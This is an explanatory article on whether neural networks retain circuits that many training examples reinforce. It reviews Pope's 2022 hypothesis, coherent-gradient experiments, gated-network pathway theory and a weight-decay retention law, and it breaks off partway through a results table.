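# Do neural networks keep the circuits that more training examples reinforce?

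## What does the hypothesis claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to bring the network's outputs on a set of examples closer to the right ones. Because all the examples share the same weights, an adjustment that helps with one can undo part of what earlier adjustments achieved for another. In *Hypothesis: gradient descent prefers general circuits*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Quintin Pope (2022) proposed that the parts of a network that help with many examples should last because training keeps repairing them, while parts that help with only one example are seldom repaired and should fade. If Pope is right, this helps explain what a network remembers, and why networks with ample room to memorise their training data often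 learn rules instead.

### How training changes a network

During training, the loss measures how wrong the network is. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and its usual loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. This loss is about 0.69 when the probability is 0.5 and 0.01 when it is 0.99. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises or falls as that weight changes. Gradient descent moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

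Computing the gradient over a whole training set is expensive. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore uses a small random selection of examples, a minibatch, at each step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{i \in B_t} \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t)$$

Here θ is the set of all weights, B is the minibatch at step t, ℓ is the loss on example i, and η is the learning rate, which scales the step. An exposure is one presentation of an example, and an epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Many training recipes add weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each step. A weight then shrinks towards zero unless gradient updates counteract the decay.

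Nothing in the formula protects old learning. A step for example j changes the loss on example i by roughly −η times the dot product of the two gradients. The step therefore lowers the loss on i if the gradients point in similar directions and raises it if they point in opposed directions, which is called interference. In the extreme case, catastrophic forgetting, a network that has learned task A loses it while training only on task B. Retention is whatever remains usable after such further training.

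Pope also relies on the idea of a circuit. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define a circuit as a subgraph of a network, made up of features, which are patterns that neurons respond to, and the weighted connections between them. They found neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that detect curves at particular angles, and could read from the weights how the network builds these detectors from simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers. Here, a circuit means a set of weights that together carry out one identifiable computation. A reinforcing update is a weight update that strengthens a given circuit.

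### The argument of 2022

Pope's illustration uses attention heads, which are components of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Each head has query-key weights, which determine which input tokens it draws on, and output-value weights, which determine what it then contributes to the answer.

Suppose the network has to memorise two input-output pairs. It can give each pair its own head, so that head 1 responds to input 1 and triggers output 1, and head 2 does the same for the second pair. Or it can use a single head, whose query-key part responds to either input and whose output-value part produces the matching output. Both arrangements fit the training data perfectly, but SGD strengthens head 1 only when input 1 comes up, whereas it strengthens the combined head when either input does. In a training set of 1,000 examples presented one at a time, each separate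 head gets one reinforcing update per epoch and 999 others that may damage it. The combined head gets two reinforcing updates, so the average gap between them is half as long. Pope expects the combined head to eventually replace both separate heads.

Neither arrangement has learned a rule, and Pope expects both to fail on unseen inputs. In the post, a circuit's "generality" is the number of training examples for which it produces correct predictions, so a lookup table for two facts is more general than a lookup table for one. A general circuit here is one that helps to predict many training examples, whether or not it works on new inputs. A memorising circuit (Pope writes "shallow") gives the right answer for one example or a few. Pope links generality to rules later in the argument. As circuits merge and have to cover more and more examples, Pope thinks a single circuit can eventually fit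 in further correct predictions only by modelling the process that generated the data.

Putting two memorised pairs into one head doesn't by itself make them share weights, though the toy case assumes it does. If input 1 uses one set of weights inside the head and input 2 uses another, an update for input 1 does nothing for input 2, and the "general" circuit is really two memorising circuits in the same head. The circuit gets extra reinforcement only where the gradients of the two examples point in similar directions on the same weights. Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues make this condition central to their account in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*. They propose that language models reach solutions that generalise because of gradients shared between examples, and report that this idea helps to explain how circuits emerge.

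### Three claims in one

The post runs together claims that could be true or false independently.

The formation claim is that general circuits form faster because more examples push the weights towards them. But Pope adds that memorising circuits are easier to form and so tend to come first. The claim is therefore that, of two circuits that are equally hard to form, the one that serves more examples should appear sooner. A fair test has to vary the number of examples a circuit serves while keeping difficulty constant. Natural data rarely allow that, since common patterns are often simple too.

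The survival claim is that general circuits, once they exist, last longer than memorising ones. Pope's reason is that they recover better from damage, and the argument gives no reason to think they are harder to damage. This explanation can be tested by removing every example that a general circuit serves and continuing to train on other data. If Pope is right, the general circuit should then have no advantage, because no examples remain to repair it. If it still outlasted a memorising circuit, something else would explain its durability, perhaps the size or arrangement of its weights.

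The most ambitious claim, the displacement claim, is that general circuits replace memorising ones because they receive more reinforcement. Pope proposed it to explain grokking, a jump in accuracy on unseen data long after a network has fitted its training data. Observing such a replacement doesn't show that reinforcement caused it. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also describes a general circuit taking over from a memorising one, but attributes this to weight decay, which favours whichever circuit gets its answers with smaller weights. Pope also expects weight decay to help, by wearing down memorising circuits more than general ones, so finding that it speeds up the replacement wouldn't favour either explanation.

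A possible bias toward simplicity complicates the hypothesis further. Pope concedes that general circuits are more likely to be simple, other things being equal, and other researchers hold that randomly initialised networks favour simple functions even before SGD begins. Thirteen days after the post, in reply to a forum question from Hebbar (2022), *Favorite / most obscure research on understanding DNNs?*, Pope was "not certain the hypothesis is correct" and had come to suspect that biases toward generality and simplicity have identical effects on a model's internals. If so, the main value of the generality idea would be that people find it easier to picture. This is a considerable retreat from the original claim, because two biases with identical effects would be very hard to tell apart by experiment.

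### Why counting updates is harder than it looks

The number of times a circuit's weights change is a nearly useless measure of how often the circuit is reinforced. In a dense network, almost every weight changes at almost every step, whichever examples are in the minibatch.

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, measured how those changes affect the loss. At each step they multiplied every weight's movement by the slope of the loss over the whole training set, which splits the total change in loss into one contribution per weight. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, weights rarely had no effect, but barely more than half of those with an effect reduced the loss in a typical step (50.66% in a residual network trained using SGD with momentum). Individual weights didn't help consistently either. They helped in about half of the steps and hurt in the rest, and in that residual network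 a weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average. Reinforcement is a small surplus of helpful movement over harmful movement, so it can't be measured by counting changes.

Because of rounding, training can update a weight without changing the value the network computes with. Large models often train with two copies of the weights, an exact one that accumulates every tiny update and a rounded one used for computing. In the reinforcement-learning setting of *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a weight in the middle of a rounding interval needs about 13 consistent steps before its rounded copy changes. Over a whole training run, the kind of training matters more. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compared models before and after further training and found typically 0.6% to 18.8% of the rounded weights unchanged after supervised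 fine-tuning (training on worked examples), against 36% to 92% after reinforcement learning. It is therefore fair to say that almost every weight changes in ordinary training on examples, but not in reinforcement learning.

The useful quantities are the number of reinforcing updates, their size and their timing. With larger minibatches, serving more examples can increase the size of the pushes a circuit gets without increasing their number. With 1,000 examples and minibatches of 100, a circuit that serves one example gets a push from it in one step out of ten. A circuit that serves 100 examples already gets a push in virtually every step, so one that serves 500 gets larger pushes rather than more of them. If each step uses the entire training set, every example contributes to every update, and the difference in frequency disappears. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained their networks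 this way in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, and a general circuit still displaced the memorising solution. How often the circuit was reinforced can't be the reason there, though a larger combined push still could be.

The gradient is also largest where the prediction is poor, although Pope writes of SGD reinforcing circuits "for making correct predictions". With the logarithmic loss, the size of the gradient on the correct answer's score is one minus that answer's probability, so it is 0.5 at a probability of 50% and 0.01 at 99%. Fifty examples at 99% whose gradients all point the same way therefore have about the same effect as one example at 50%. A successful general circuit may be reinforced often but very weakly.

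Damage and decay continue between the updates that reinforce a circuit, so the timing of those updates matters. Ten such updates in the first hour of training leave the circuit in a different condition at the end than ten spread over the whole run.

These quantities all differ from how often an example appears. For example, a name that occurs only once in the training data can still pass through a circuit that every page of text has strengthened, such as one that copies a token from earlier in the passage.

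### The proposed tests, and how near anyone has come to running them

The post reports no experiments that test the hypothesis, but it proposes two. Both use saliency, a score for how much a given neuron contributed to a given output. Pope mentions integrated gradients and Shapley values as ways to compute it. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) uses another method, conductance, which measures how much of the input's contribution to a prediction passes through a particular hidden neuron.

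For the histogram test, a researcher records every neuron's saliency on every prediction, takes each neuron's median, and plots the medians once per epoch. Early in training, when memorising circuits dominate, most neurons should matter for only a few outputs and have medians near zero. Later, a small group should matter for many outputs, giving the histogram a longer right tail. The test would miss moderately general circuits, because a neuron that is vital for 40% of the inputs and irrelevant to the rest still has a median of zero. It can also mistake a neuron with several unrelated functions for part of a general circuit, because such a neuron may have high saliency on many inputs. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

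The deletion test finds the k most salient neurons at each epoch and removes them. If predictions come to depend more on a few circuits, removing these k neurons should do more damage as training goes on.

Nobody seems to have run either test exactly as Pope described it, but several studies come close. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) resembles the histogram test. It follows the 500 neurons most specialised for a concept through the training of BLOOM, a multilingual language model, and describes a shift from language-specific neurons to neurons shared across several languages. Nanda and colleagues ran a kind of deletion test on small transformers that learn addition modulo 113. They identified the general circuit in the finished network, subtracted its contribution at earlier points in training, and measured the loss on the training examples. Between epochs 1,400 and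 9,400, the loss without the circuit rose while the ordinary training loss stayed flat, so the network was increasingly relying on the general circuit for examples it had already memorised.

The closest study in a language model is *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, by Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026). They studied subject-verb agreement ("the keys to the cabinet *are*") in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and ten training runs of a smaller one. At each checkpoint they ranked neurons by an attribution score, then counted how many of the top-ranked ones they had to interfere with to control at least half of the agreement behaviour. This reverses Pope's test by fixing the amount of damage and counting the neurons needed to cause it. The models had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, and after that the number of neurons needed generally fell while accuracy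 stayed high.

The neuron count fell unevenly. In the larger model it dropped from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then returned to 41 by step 50,000. In two of the smaller runs it rebounded sharply when the training loss spiked. Yao and colleagues do not identify a cause for the trend, but they conjecture that the early, diffuse circuit serves as scaffolding for a more specialised one. Their result also concerns a single behaviour becoming concentrated in fewer neurons, whereas Pope's hypothesis requires neurons that serve more examples.

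Differences between circuit diagrams can mislead someone counting the examples a circuit serves. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applied an automatic circuit-finding method to a copying task in five Pythia models, using tokens from four bands of frequency in the training data. The method returned visibly different circuits for rare and common tokens, and larger ones for rare tokens. But connections found with one band also worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core of connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests found no reliable sign that rare tokens have circuits of their own, although the diagrams alone suggested that they do.

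Even perfect versions of both saliency tests would show only that general circuits replace memorising ones, not why. Pope acknowledged this, writing "I'm unsure how to investigate this specific hypothesis" about the cause. The post's only suggestion was to find a general circuit and a set of memorising circuits that make the same predictions, record the gradients each receives, and hope for a clear pattern.

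Tracing how individual training examples shape a circuit has since become possible, at least in small networks. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) breaks a trained model's prediction into a sum of contributions, one for each combination of weight, training example and training step, plus a separate term for weight decay. Summing these contributions over a circuit's weights would show which examples built the circuit, how strongly and when. Nobody has yet used the method this way. Eichin and colleagues leave circuits to future work and caution that the method does not give causal explanations. It also requires a lot of computation, because the full breakdown has an entry for every combination of step, weight, example and output.

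A causal test needs an intervention, such as training two networks on the same task with 100 examples supporting the general circuit in one and only 10 in the other, where each of the 10 is weighted ten times as heavily in the loss. If the examples are similar enough, the total gradient toward the general circuit is about equal in both networks, and only the number of reinforcing updates differs. If the general circuit then prevails equally often and equally fast in both setups, frequency as such is not the cause, and the hypothesis would need to be restated in terms of the total gradient.

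## Why would a circuit used by many examples form faster?

Training updates the weights using a gradient summed over examples, and that alone is much of the reason to expect a circuit used by many examples to form faster. Two years before Pope's post, Chatterjee (2020) proposed in *Coherent Gradients* that networks find common patterns because similar examples have similar gradients, which add up, while the gradients of unrelated examples do not. Chatterjee wanted to explain why networks with enough capacity to memorise their training data still generalise. The argument covers which solutions grow first, but not how long they last.

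### How shared gradients add up

Take two training examples, a and b. Suppose the network can improve on a in two equally good ways that use separate weights, and that one of these ways also helps with b, which has a second way of its own too. Each example's gradient then has a private part and a shared part, and the total is

$$g = g_a + g_b = g_{a1} + 2\,g_{ab} + g_{b1}$$

The weights behind the shared solution move twice as far as the weights behind either private one.

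The effect on the loss is larger still. A small step along the summed gradient lowers the total loss by about the learning rate times the squared length of that gradient, which expands into

$$\|g\|^2 = \sum_i \|g_i\|^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} g_i \cdot g_j$$

Suppose there are m examples, each with a gradient of length 1. If the gradients are all at right angles to each other, so that improving on one example does nothing for the others, the products in the second sum are zero and the total is m. If the gradients are identical, every product is 1 and the total is m². With 100 examples, the two totals are 100 and 10,000. Averaging the gradients instead of summing them shrinks both totals by the same factor, so the loss still falls m times faster when the gradients are identical. If gradients oppose each other, their products are negative and the total can drop below m.

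This argument is about the size of the combined push, whereas Pope counts reinforcing updates. The two are nearly interchangeable when a circuit is forming, because many small pushes over one pass through the data add up to about the same total as a few large ones, provided the weights move little in between. Chatterjee reports that training on the whole dataset at every step, which removes any difference in frequency, led to qualitatively similar generalisation.

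### Tests with wrong labels and clipped gradients

The similarity between examples' gradients depends on the current weights and changes during training, so Chatterjee could not set it directly. Chatterjee instead lowered it by giving some examples wrong labels. Two handwritten 4s both labelled "4" push the weights in similar directions, and relabelling one as "7" removes much of that similarity.

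The experiment used MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units. Chatterjee made four noisy versions of the data by shuffling the labels of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images. Some shuffled labels are still correct by chance, so 25% noise leaves about 77.5% of the labels correct. Training ran for 100,000 steps with minibatches of 100 and no weight decay or other explicit regularisation.

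The network eventually fitted all five versions perfectly, but took longer on the noisier ones. Within a partly noisy dataset, it learned the correctly labelled images first, about as fast as it learned the clean dataset. It learned the mislabelled images at a pace closer to that of the fully random dataset. The correctly labelled images also took longer to learn when there were fewer of them, as we would expect if learning one helps the network learn the others.

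Competition from thousands of correctly labelled 4s may partly explain why a mislabelled 4 is slow to learn, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Learning was slowest in the version with 100% noise, which has no correct majority, so lack of support may also play a role.

Chatterjee then tried to remove the unshared directions. At each step and for each weight, a modified SGD compared the 100 gradients in the minibatch and clipped the c largest and c smallest to less extreme values. This greatly weakens the influence of one or two outlying examples but barely changes an update that many examples support. With c at 2 or more, training accuracy never rose above the share of correct labels, which suggests that the network had largely stopped memorising the wrong ones. With heavy clipping, accuracy eventually peaked and fell, partly because a clipped update may no longer point in a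 direction that reduces the loss.

Clipping individual gradients takes too much computation for large networks, so *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) averaged the gradients within three groups of 256 images and took the median of the three averages for each weight. The paper tested this method by training ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photos, with half the images replaced by random noise. Ordinary SGD learned both halves, while the median method learned the real photos and almost none of the noise. When all the images were noise, the median method learned nothing.

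These interventions are good evidence that memorising depends on gradient directions that few examples support, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary data. On unmodified ImageNet, the median method only narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy from 47.15 to 43.34 percentage points, so most of the overfitting remained.

### Is it the company or the example?

Networks could still learn common examples faster only because those examples are simple, so Chatterjee and Zielinski tried to separate the effects of commonness and simplicity. They trained ResNet-50 eight times, stopping each time at 50% training accuracy, and scored every ImageNet image by how many runs got it wrong. The images that the network reliably learned early had more similar gradients than those it learned late.

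They then trained AlexNet, an older and simpler image classifier, on one image at a time, using 500 of the easiest images and 500 of the hardest. An easy image took 43.12 steps on average and a hard one 40.76, a difference that was not statistically significant. The easy images were easier only when the network trained on them together with other easy images. No one has come much closer to holding difficulty constant, but the test may be weak. A network with millions of weights can fit a single image by shifting its output toward one answer for every input, without recognizing anything in the picture.

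For whole datasets, Chatterjee and Zielinski measured how many examples in a sample benefit, on average, from a training step taken for one of them. The figure is 1 if every example helps only itself. In a sample of 50,000 ImageNet photos, it peaked at about 40 with ResNet-50, but usually stayed below 5 when the images were noise. With AlexNet, it reached 40 on noise as well, seemingly because the layers behaved differently. In AlexNet's first layer the figure for noise was close to 1, so each image was pushing those weights in its own direction, while later layers treated all the images alike. A high average over the whole network therefore doesn't rule out memorisation in one layer.

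A common pattern in the data isn't enough to align gradients from the start of training. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) tracked gradient alignment in networks trained on time series. Networks that started from random weights had almost no alignment until between steps 64 and 256, and their loss began to fall only then. In networks already trained on language, gradients were aligned and loss fell from the first step. This fits Chatterjee's view that similarity between examples starts out crude and builds up during training. The timing alone doesn't show that alignment caused the drop in loss, because both could result from the network learning useful features.

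### Why depth turns a small advantage into a large one

In a model with a single layer of weights, the average gradient along a shared direction stays larger than the others by a constant factor. Chatterjee and Zielinski illustrate this with four training examples, each with one feature of its own and one that all four share. The average gradient on the shared feature's weight is four times as large as on any other weight throughout training.

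With a second layer, each feature instead contributes through the product of two weights, u and w. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight, so growth in either speeds up growth in the other. Both features grow roughly exponentially at first, and the shared one has the higher rate.

Suppose two pathways start at strength 0.01 and grow exponentially, one at twice the rate of the other. When the faster one reaches 0.5, it has grown 50-fold. The slower one has grown by the square root of 50, about 7-fold, to 0.07. If a strength of 0.5 is enough to solve the task, the error disappears, and so does the gradient for both pathways. The slower one remains in the network at about 0.07 but contributes little.

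By the same arithmetic, the two pathways would have reached 0.5 together if the slower one had started at 0.07 instead of 0.01. Such a head start matters because Pope expects memorising circuits to be easier to form. Chatterjee and Zielinski tested head starts in a network with two hidden neurons, only one of which received the shared feature. That neuron's outgoing weight overtook the memorising neuron's even when the latter started 10 or 20 times higher, but with a large enough head start the memorising neuron's weight stayed larger.

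### The neural race

In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) derived learning speeds for whole pathways from input to output in gated deep linear networks. These pathways are closer to circuits than gradient directions are. In a plain linear network, every layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so the network can compute only linear functions. Gates remove that limit by switching units and connections on or off depending on the input. The researchers set the gates by hand and let only the weights learn. Each path through the network then behaves like a linear network, for which the learning equations are much easier to solve.

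The gradient on a weight matrix in such a network is a sum over all the paths that run through it, so, other things being equal, a matrix on many paths learns faster. Saxe and colleagues call this pathway counting. It is the same adding of gradients that Chatterjee describes, applied to parts of a network.

Their main example is a routing task. An item can arrive at any of M inputs, and the network has to deliver the matching answer at any of M outputs, which makes M² possible routes. The network could solve this with a separate hidden pathway for every route, with one hidden pathway for all of them, or with something in between. If P is the number of routes that share a hidden pathway, and training covers all routes, learning follows

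$$\tau \frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{\sqrt{P}}{M^2}\, E\, h\, v$$

$$\tau \frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{P}{M^2}\, E\, v^2$$

Here v is the strength of the input and output weights for one pattern in the data, h is the strength of the hidden weights between them, and τ sets the time scale. E is the remaining error, S − hv²D. S measures how strongly the pattern in the input correlates with the correct output, and D measures how much the inputs vary along that pattern. The error reaches zero when the pathway has learned the pattern.

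In these equations, P only multiplies the speed at which weights grow. With 10 inputs and 10 outputs, a separate pathway for each route has P = 1, and both multipliers are 0.01. If all 100 routes share one pathway, the multipliers are 0.1 for the outer weights and 1 for the hidden weights, so at equal strengths they grow 10 and 100 times as fast as in a separate pathway. In a network that contains both arrangements, the shared pathway removes most of the error before the separate ones have grown much. The equations describe gradient descent on the full dataset, so P again counts the tasks that contribute to each update, not the number of updates.

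To find out whether a network had learned separate pathways or a shared one, Saxe and colleagues trained it on only some of the routes and tested it on the others. A shared pathway can handle an untrained route if training included that input and that output in other combinations, but separate pathways can't. In the toy task with 10 inputs and 10 outputs, errors on untrained routes were large when training covered few routes, and the network reliably learned the shared solution once training covered about 40% of them. With fewer routes, the shared pathway's lead over the separate ones was too small.

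They repeated the test with real images, creating the different inputs and outputs by transformations such as rotating the images and permuting the labels. MNIST had 10,000 routes and CIFAR-10 had 1,600. Performance on untrained routes again became nearly as good as on trained ones at about 40%. The results agree closely, but all three tests used the same kind of task and hand-chosen gates, so there is little reason to expect 40% in other networks.

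The result also depended on small initial weights. Networks with large initial weights learned the trained routes just as well but failed on the rest. Saxe and colleagues explain that strong random connections already supply enough features to solve the task, so the network's internal representations need to change little. Similarly, if both pathways in the earlier illustration start at 0.2 instead of 0.01, the faster one needs to grow only 2.5-fold to reach 0.5, and by then the slower one is at 0.32 and still contributing much of the output. The balance of the initial weights can matter as well as their overall size. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) applied the race to a network with two hidden neurons and found that an imbalance between the initial weights within each pathway can determine whether the pathways specialise.

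### Ordinary networks, and a case where sharing loses

The common ReLU network learns its own gates instead of having them set by hand, because each unit passes on its input when it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) identifies the gated network that learns in exactly the same way as a given ReLU network, for a task where the right answer depends on an item and on one of three contexts. Some properties of an item were the same in every context, and others applied in only one.

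Every neuron in the ReLU network served more than one context. The matching gated network had one pathway that was always active and three that were each active in two of the three contexts. Jarvis and colleagues proved that the always-active pathway learns faster than any other module the network could form, and that the whole arrangement learns faster than any other possible in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The last step of the proof compares the two remaining candidates by simulation. With four contexts, each context pathway served three of them, and with five, each served four. The network shared pathways this widely even though each pathway then produced wrong outputs in some contexts, which other pathways had to learn to cancel.

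This is better evidence for the formation claim than the routing task, because nobody specified what the network should share. However, the method gives insight only when a few pathways can describe the network, and with a second hidden layer the match was no longer exact from run to run.

The same paper contains a small task in which circuits used by one example each beat circuits used by two. Four points lie at the corners of a square, with coordinates of ±1, and opposite corners share a label. A third coordinate is Δ for one label and −Δ for the other. A network can use the third coordinate, with one pathway for each label, or give each point its own pathway.

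A pathway forms faster when the examples it serves give it a larger total push. In a pathway that serves two opposite corners, the first two coordinates cancel and the third adds up, so the total push is proportional to 2Δ. In a pathway that serves one point, the push is proportional to that point's length, √(2 + Δ²). The two are equal when Δ is √(2/3), or about 0.82, and above that value the shared pathway gets the larger push. Jarvis and colleagues found that ReLU networks switched solutions at about this value. Below it, the networks learned the four points separately, although the shared solution would have worked for any Δ above zero.

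A circuit forms faster if the gradients it receives have a larger sum after cancellation. Serving more examples is only one way to get a larger sum, and it is not always enough. Two examples that share a faint pattern can have a smaller combined gradient in the shared direction than one example has in its own.

### After the common examples have been learned

The gradient along a shared direction also shrinks as the network learns to predict the examples that share it, because well-predicted examples produce almost no gradient under the logarithmic loss. If the common examples reach that point first, the hard ones supply most of the gradient for the rest of training.

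Chatterjee observed this in the MNIST experiment by estimating how much of each step's fall in loss came from correctly labelled images and how much from mislabelled ones, using a sample of 400 images and 600 weights. At 25% and 50% noise, the correctly labelled images contributed more at first. After a few steps this reversed, and the mislabelled images supplied most of the gradient for most of the remaining training. At 75% noise the mislabelled images contributed more throughout because there were so many more of them. As a check, Chatterjee randomly reassigned which images counted as correct or mislabelled, and the reversal at 25% and 50% noise disappeared. The early advantage per image was harder to establish, and Chatterjee called the results for the first ten steps "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so".

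Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations*, conclude that the intuition behind Coherent Gradients "only holds early in training", while the network still gets most examples wrong. They trained a network with one hidden layer on artificial data made of 30 patterns in two classes, plus random noise. Around the sixth epoch, the noisy examples that most resembled the opposite class came to dominate the loss. In some neurons, they then pushed ordinary examples the opposite way from where those examples' own gradients would have pushed them. The hard examples therefore undid part of what the common ones had achieved, at least in those neurons, which is a stronger effect than common examples ceasing to contribute. Other neurons compensated, and the network still reached perfect training accuracy.

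In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) studied a regime in which gradient descent takes steps so large that it overshoots back and forth along the most sharply curved direction of the loss, without diverging. From the same point in training, they continued one run unchanged and another with half the learning rate, which took the second run out of this regime for a while. They tracked four groups of 50 images of cars and trucks: typical ones, ones near the boundary between the classes, ones they had shifted far from the rest of their class, and mislabelled ones.

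With a squared-error loss, the large steps helped the shifted and mislabelled images and held back the typical ones. The shifted images had all moved in the same direction, and most of their advantage vanished when Kwag and colleagues shifted them equally far in random directions instead. The number of images was the same in both cases, so the advantage depended mainly on whether their gradients lined up. With the logarithmic loss, the gradients of the shifted images still lined up but shrank by orders of magnitude as the network's predictions for them became more confident, and only the mislabelled images benefited. To benefit, a group therefore needed gradients that lined up and didn't shrink away early. The experiments used small networks and full-batch training, and the effect weakened as the number of classes grew.

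*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) links slowing progress in language model training to interference between examples, which it calls "zero-sum learning". It measures agreement between examples by dividing the size of the net change in loss by the sum of the sizes of the individual changes. If one example's loss falls by 3 and another's rises by 2, the net change is 1 and the individual changes add up to 5, so the agreement is 0.2. A value of 1 means that every example's loss moved in the same direction.

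All this probably does little to weaken the claim that a circuit used by many examples forms faster, because a circuit forms while the network still predicts its examples badly, when their gradients are large. Once the network has learned the most common patterns, the same argument applies to the remaining errors, so the next most widely shared pattern should form faster than rarer ones. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) offers some support for this sequence. It scores how well each image's gradient lines up with the network's current weights. Images with general features scored high early in training, and images with more specific but still common features scored high later. Negative scores probably marked outliers, rare images and wrong labels.

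The objection applies more strongly after a circuit has formed, when common examples no longer reinforce it at full strength. The weak gradients from well-learned common tasks may even help larger models keep rare skills. But a well-predicted example's gradient stays small only while the prediction stays good. Suppose a general circuit serves 100 examples, each predicted with 99% probability, and their gradients point the same way. Each push on the correct answer's score is 0.01, so together they add up to 1, about as much as the 0.9 from a single hard example predicted at 10%. If updates for other examples damage the circuit and the predictions drop to 90%, the combined push rises to 10, far more than the hard example's. If the same damage happens to a memorising circuit, which serves only one example, the push is only 0.1, a ninth of the hard example's. That example's probability has to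 fall much further before its push is comparable, and counts of forgetting events measure how often examples fall that far.

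## Does a circuit decay when few examples use it?

Under weight decay, a circuit that no example reinforces fades even if nothing interferes with it. How much of a circuit remains depends on how fast its examples rebuild it. *Learning Under Forgetting* (Gao, Zhang and Sun, 2026) derives a formula for this balance between decay and rebuilding, and the formula supports Pope's claim that circuits with more examples last better. But rare use can also protect a circuit by keeping it out of reach of updates that would damage it.

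### The retention law

Gao and colleagues start with a pattern whose strength w is a single number. At each step the pattern appears with probability p, and if it does, w moves a fraction η of the way towards its full strength θ. Decay then multiplies w by 1 − d, whether or not the pattern appeared. On average, one step turns w into

$$(1-d)\,[\,w + \eta p\,(\theta - w)\,]$$

Reinforcement adds less as w approaches θ, and decay removes more as w grows, so the average strength settles where the two cancel. Setting the expression equal to w and solving gives the fraction of full strength that survives:

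$$\frac{w}{\theta} = \frac{(1-d)\,\eta p}{d + (1-d)\,\eta p}$$

Suppose η is 0.1 and d is 0.0001. A pattern that appears in one step out of 100 keeps about 91% of its strength, one that appears in one step out of 1,000 keeps 50%, and one that appears in one step out of 10,000 keeps 9%. If the middle pattern appeared exactly every 1,000 steps, its strength would fall from about 54% to 49% between appearances, and each appearance would restore the loss. Retention rises gradually with frequency, and a pattern has to become 81 times as common to go from 10% retention to 90%.

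In Pope's training set of 1,000 examples, a head that serves one example has a p of 0.001, and the combined head has a p of 0.002 if both examples strengthen the same weights. The law gives 50% retention for each separate head and 67% for the combined one. Doubling p raises retention by fewer percentage points for patterns that are already common (91% to 95%) or very rare (9% to 17%). The law doesn't show the combined head replacing the separate ones, because each head's strength changes independently of the others.

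The learning rate and the frequency enter the formula only as a product. A circuit that is reinforced a tenth as often, but by updates ten times as large, settles at the same average strength, though it fluctuates more. If decay is the only source of damage, average retention therefore depends on the total reinforcement a circuit gets, and the number of updates has no separate effect.

The balance also takes time to reach. Starting from zero, a pattern with a p of 0.001 reaches only 9% of full strength after 1,000 steps, and one with a p of 0.01 reaches 61%. Decay has had little time to act by then, so strength mostly reflects the number of exposures so far.

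Gao and colleagues simulated 10,000 patterns, a few of them very common and most of them rare. The number of patterns with strength above a low threshold grew ever more slowly, then levelled off, much as the law predicts. With their settings, the law implies that only the 40 or so most common patterns keep more than half their strength, but those patterns account for about two thirds of all exposures. The simulation only checks the law's arithmetic, because each pattern was represented by a separate number that followed the assumed rule.

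### What survives when patterns share weights

For shared weights, Gao and colleagues analysed a linear model, which predicts an output by taking the dot product of a pattern's features x with a set of weights. The frequencies of all the patterns then combine into one matrix:

$$\Sigma = \sum_s p(s)\, x(s)\, x(s)^\top$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions along which the weights learn and decay independently. Each direction has an eigenvalue λ, which measures how much the data support that direction. The retention law holds for each direction, with λ in place of p.

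Suppose two patterns each have a p of 0.001 and features of length 1. If their features are at right angles, both directions have a λ of 0.001 and keep 50%. If the features are identical, their single direction has a λ of 0.002 and keeps 67%. If the features partly overlap, with a cosine of 0.5, the shared direction has a λ of 0.0015 and keeps 60%, while the direction that distinguishes them has a λ of 0.0005 and keeps 33%.

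Overlap therefore moves support from what distinguishes the patterns to what they have in common, without creating any. This is a problem for Pope's combined head, which has to produce a different output for each input. By this reasoning, it should retain what the two inputs share better than separate heads would, but retain the difference between them less well. A very rare pattern can still be retained well if its features lie mostly along directions that common patterns maintain.

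### A test in a small network

Gao and colleagues tested the idea in a network that had to learn 512 arbitrary associations, each linking an identifier to one of eight labels. Some identifiers appeared much more often than others, but the labels appeared equally often, so the network couldn't do well by guessing a popular one. Each identifier had its own 24 weights, which fed into two layers that all the identifiers shared.

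They trained it for 600 steps with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. AdamW rescales each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients and applies weight decay separately. In different runs they varied the weight decay and made a chosen quarter of the associations more common. The table gives the share of the 32 rarest associations in that quarter for which the network still gave the correct label a probability of at least 50% at the end of training.

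| Decay per step | Original frequency | 1.7 times | 2.6 times | 3.4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.006 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
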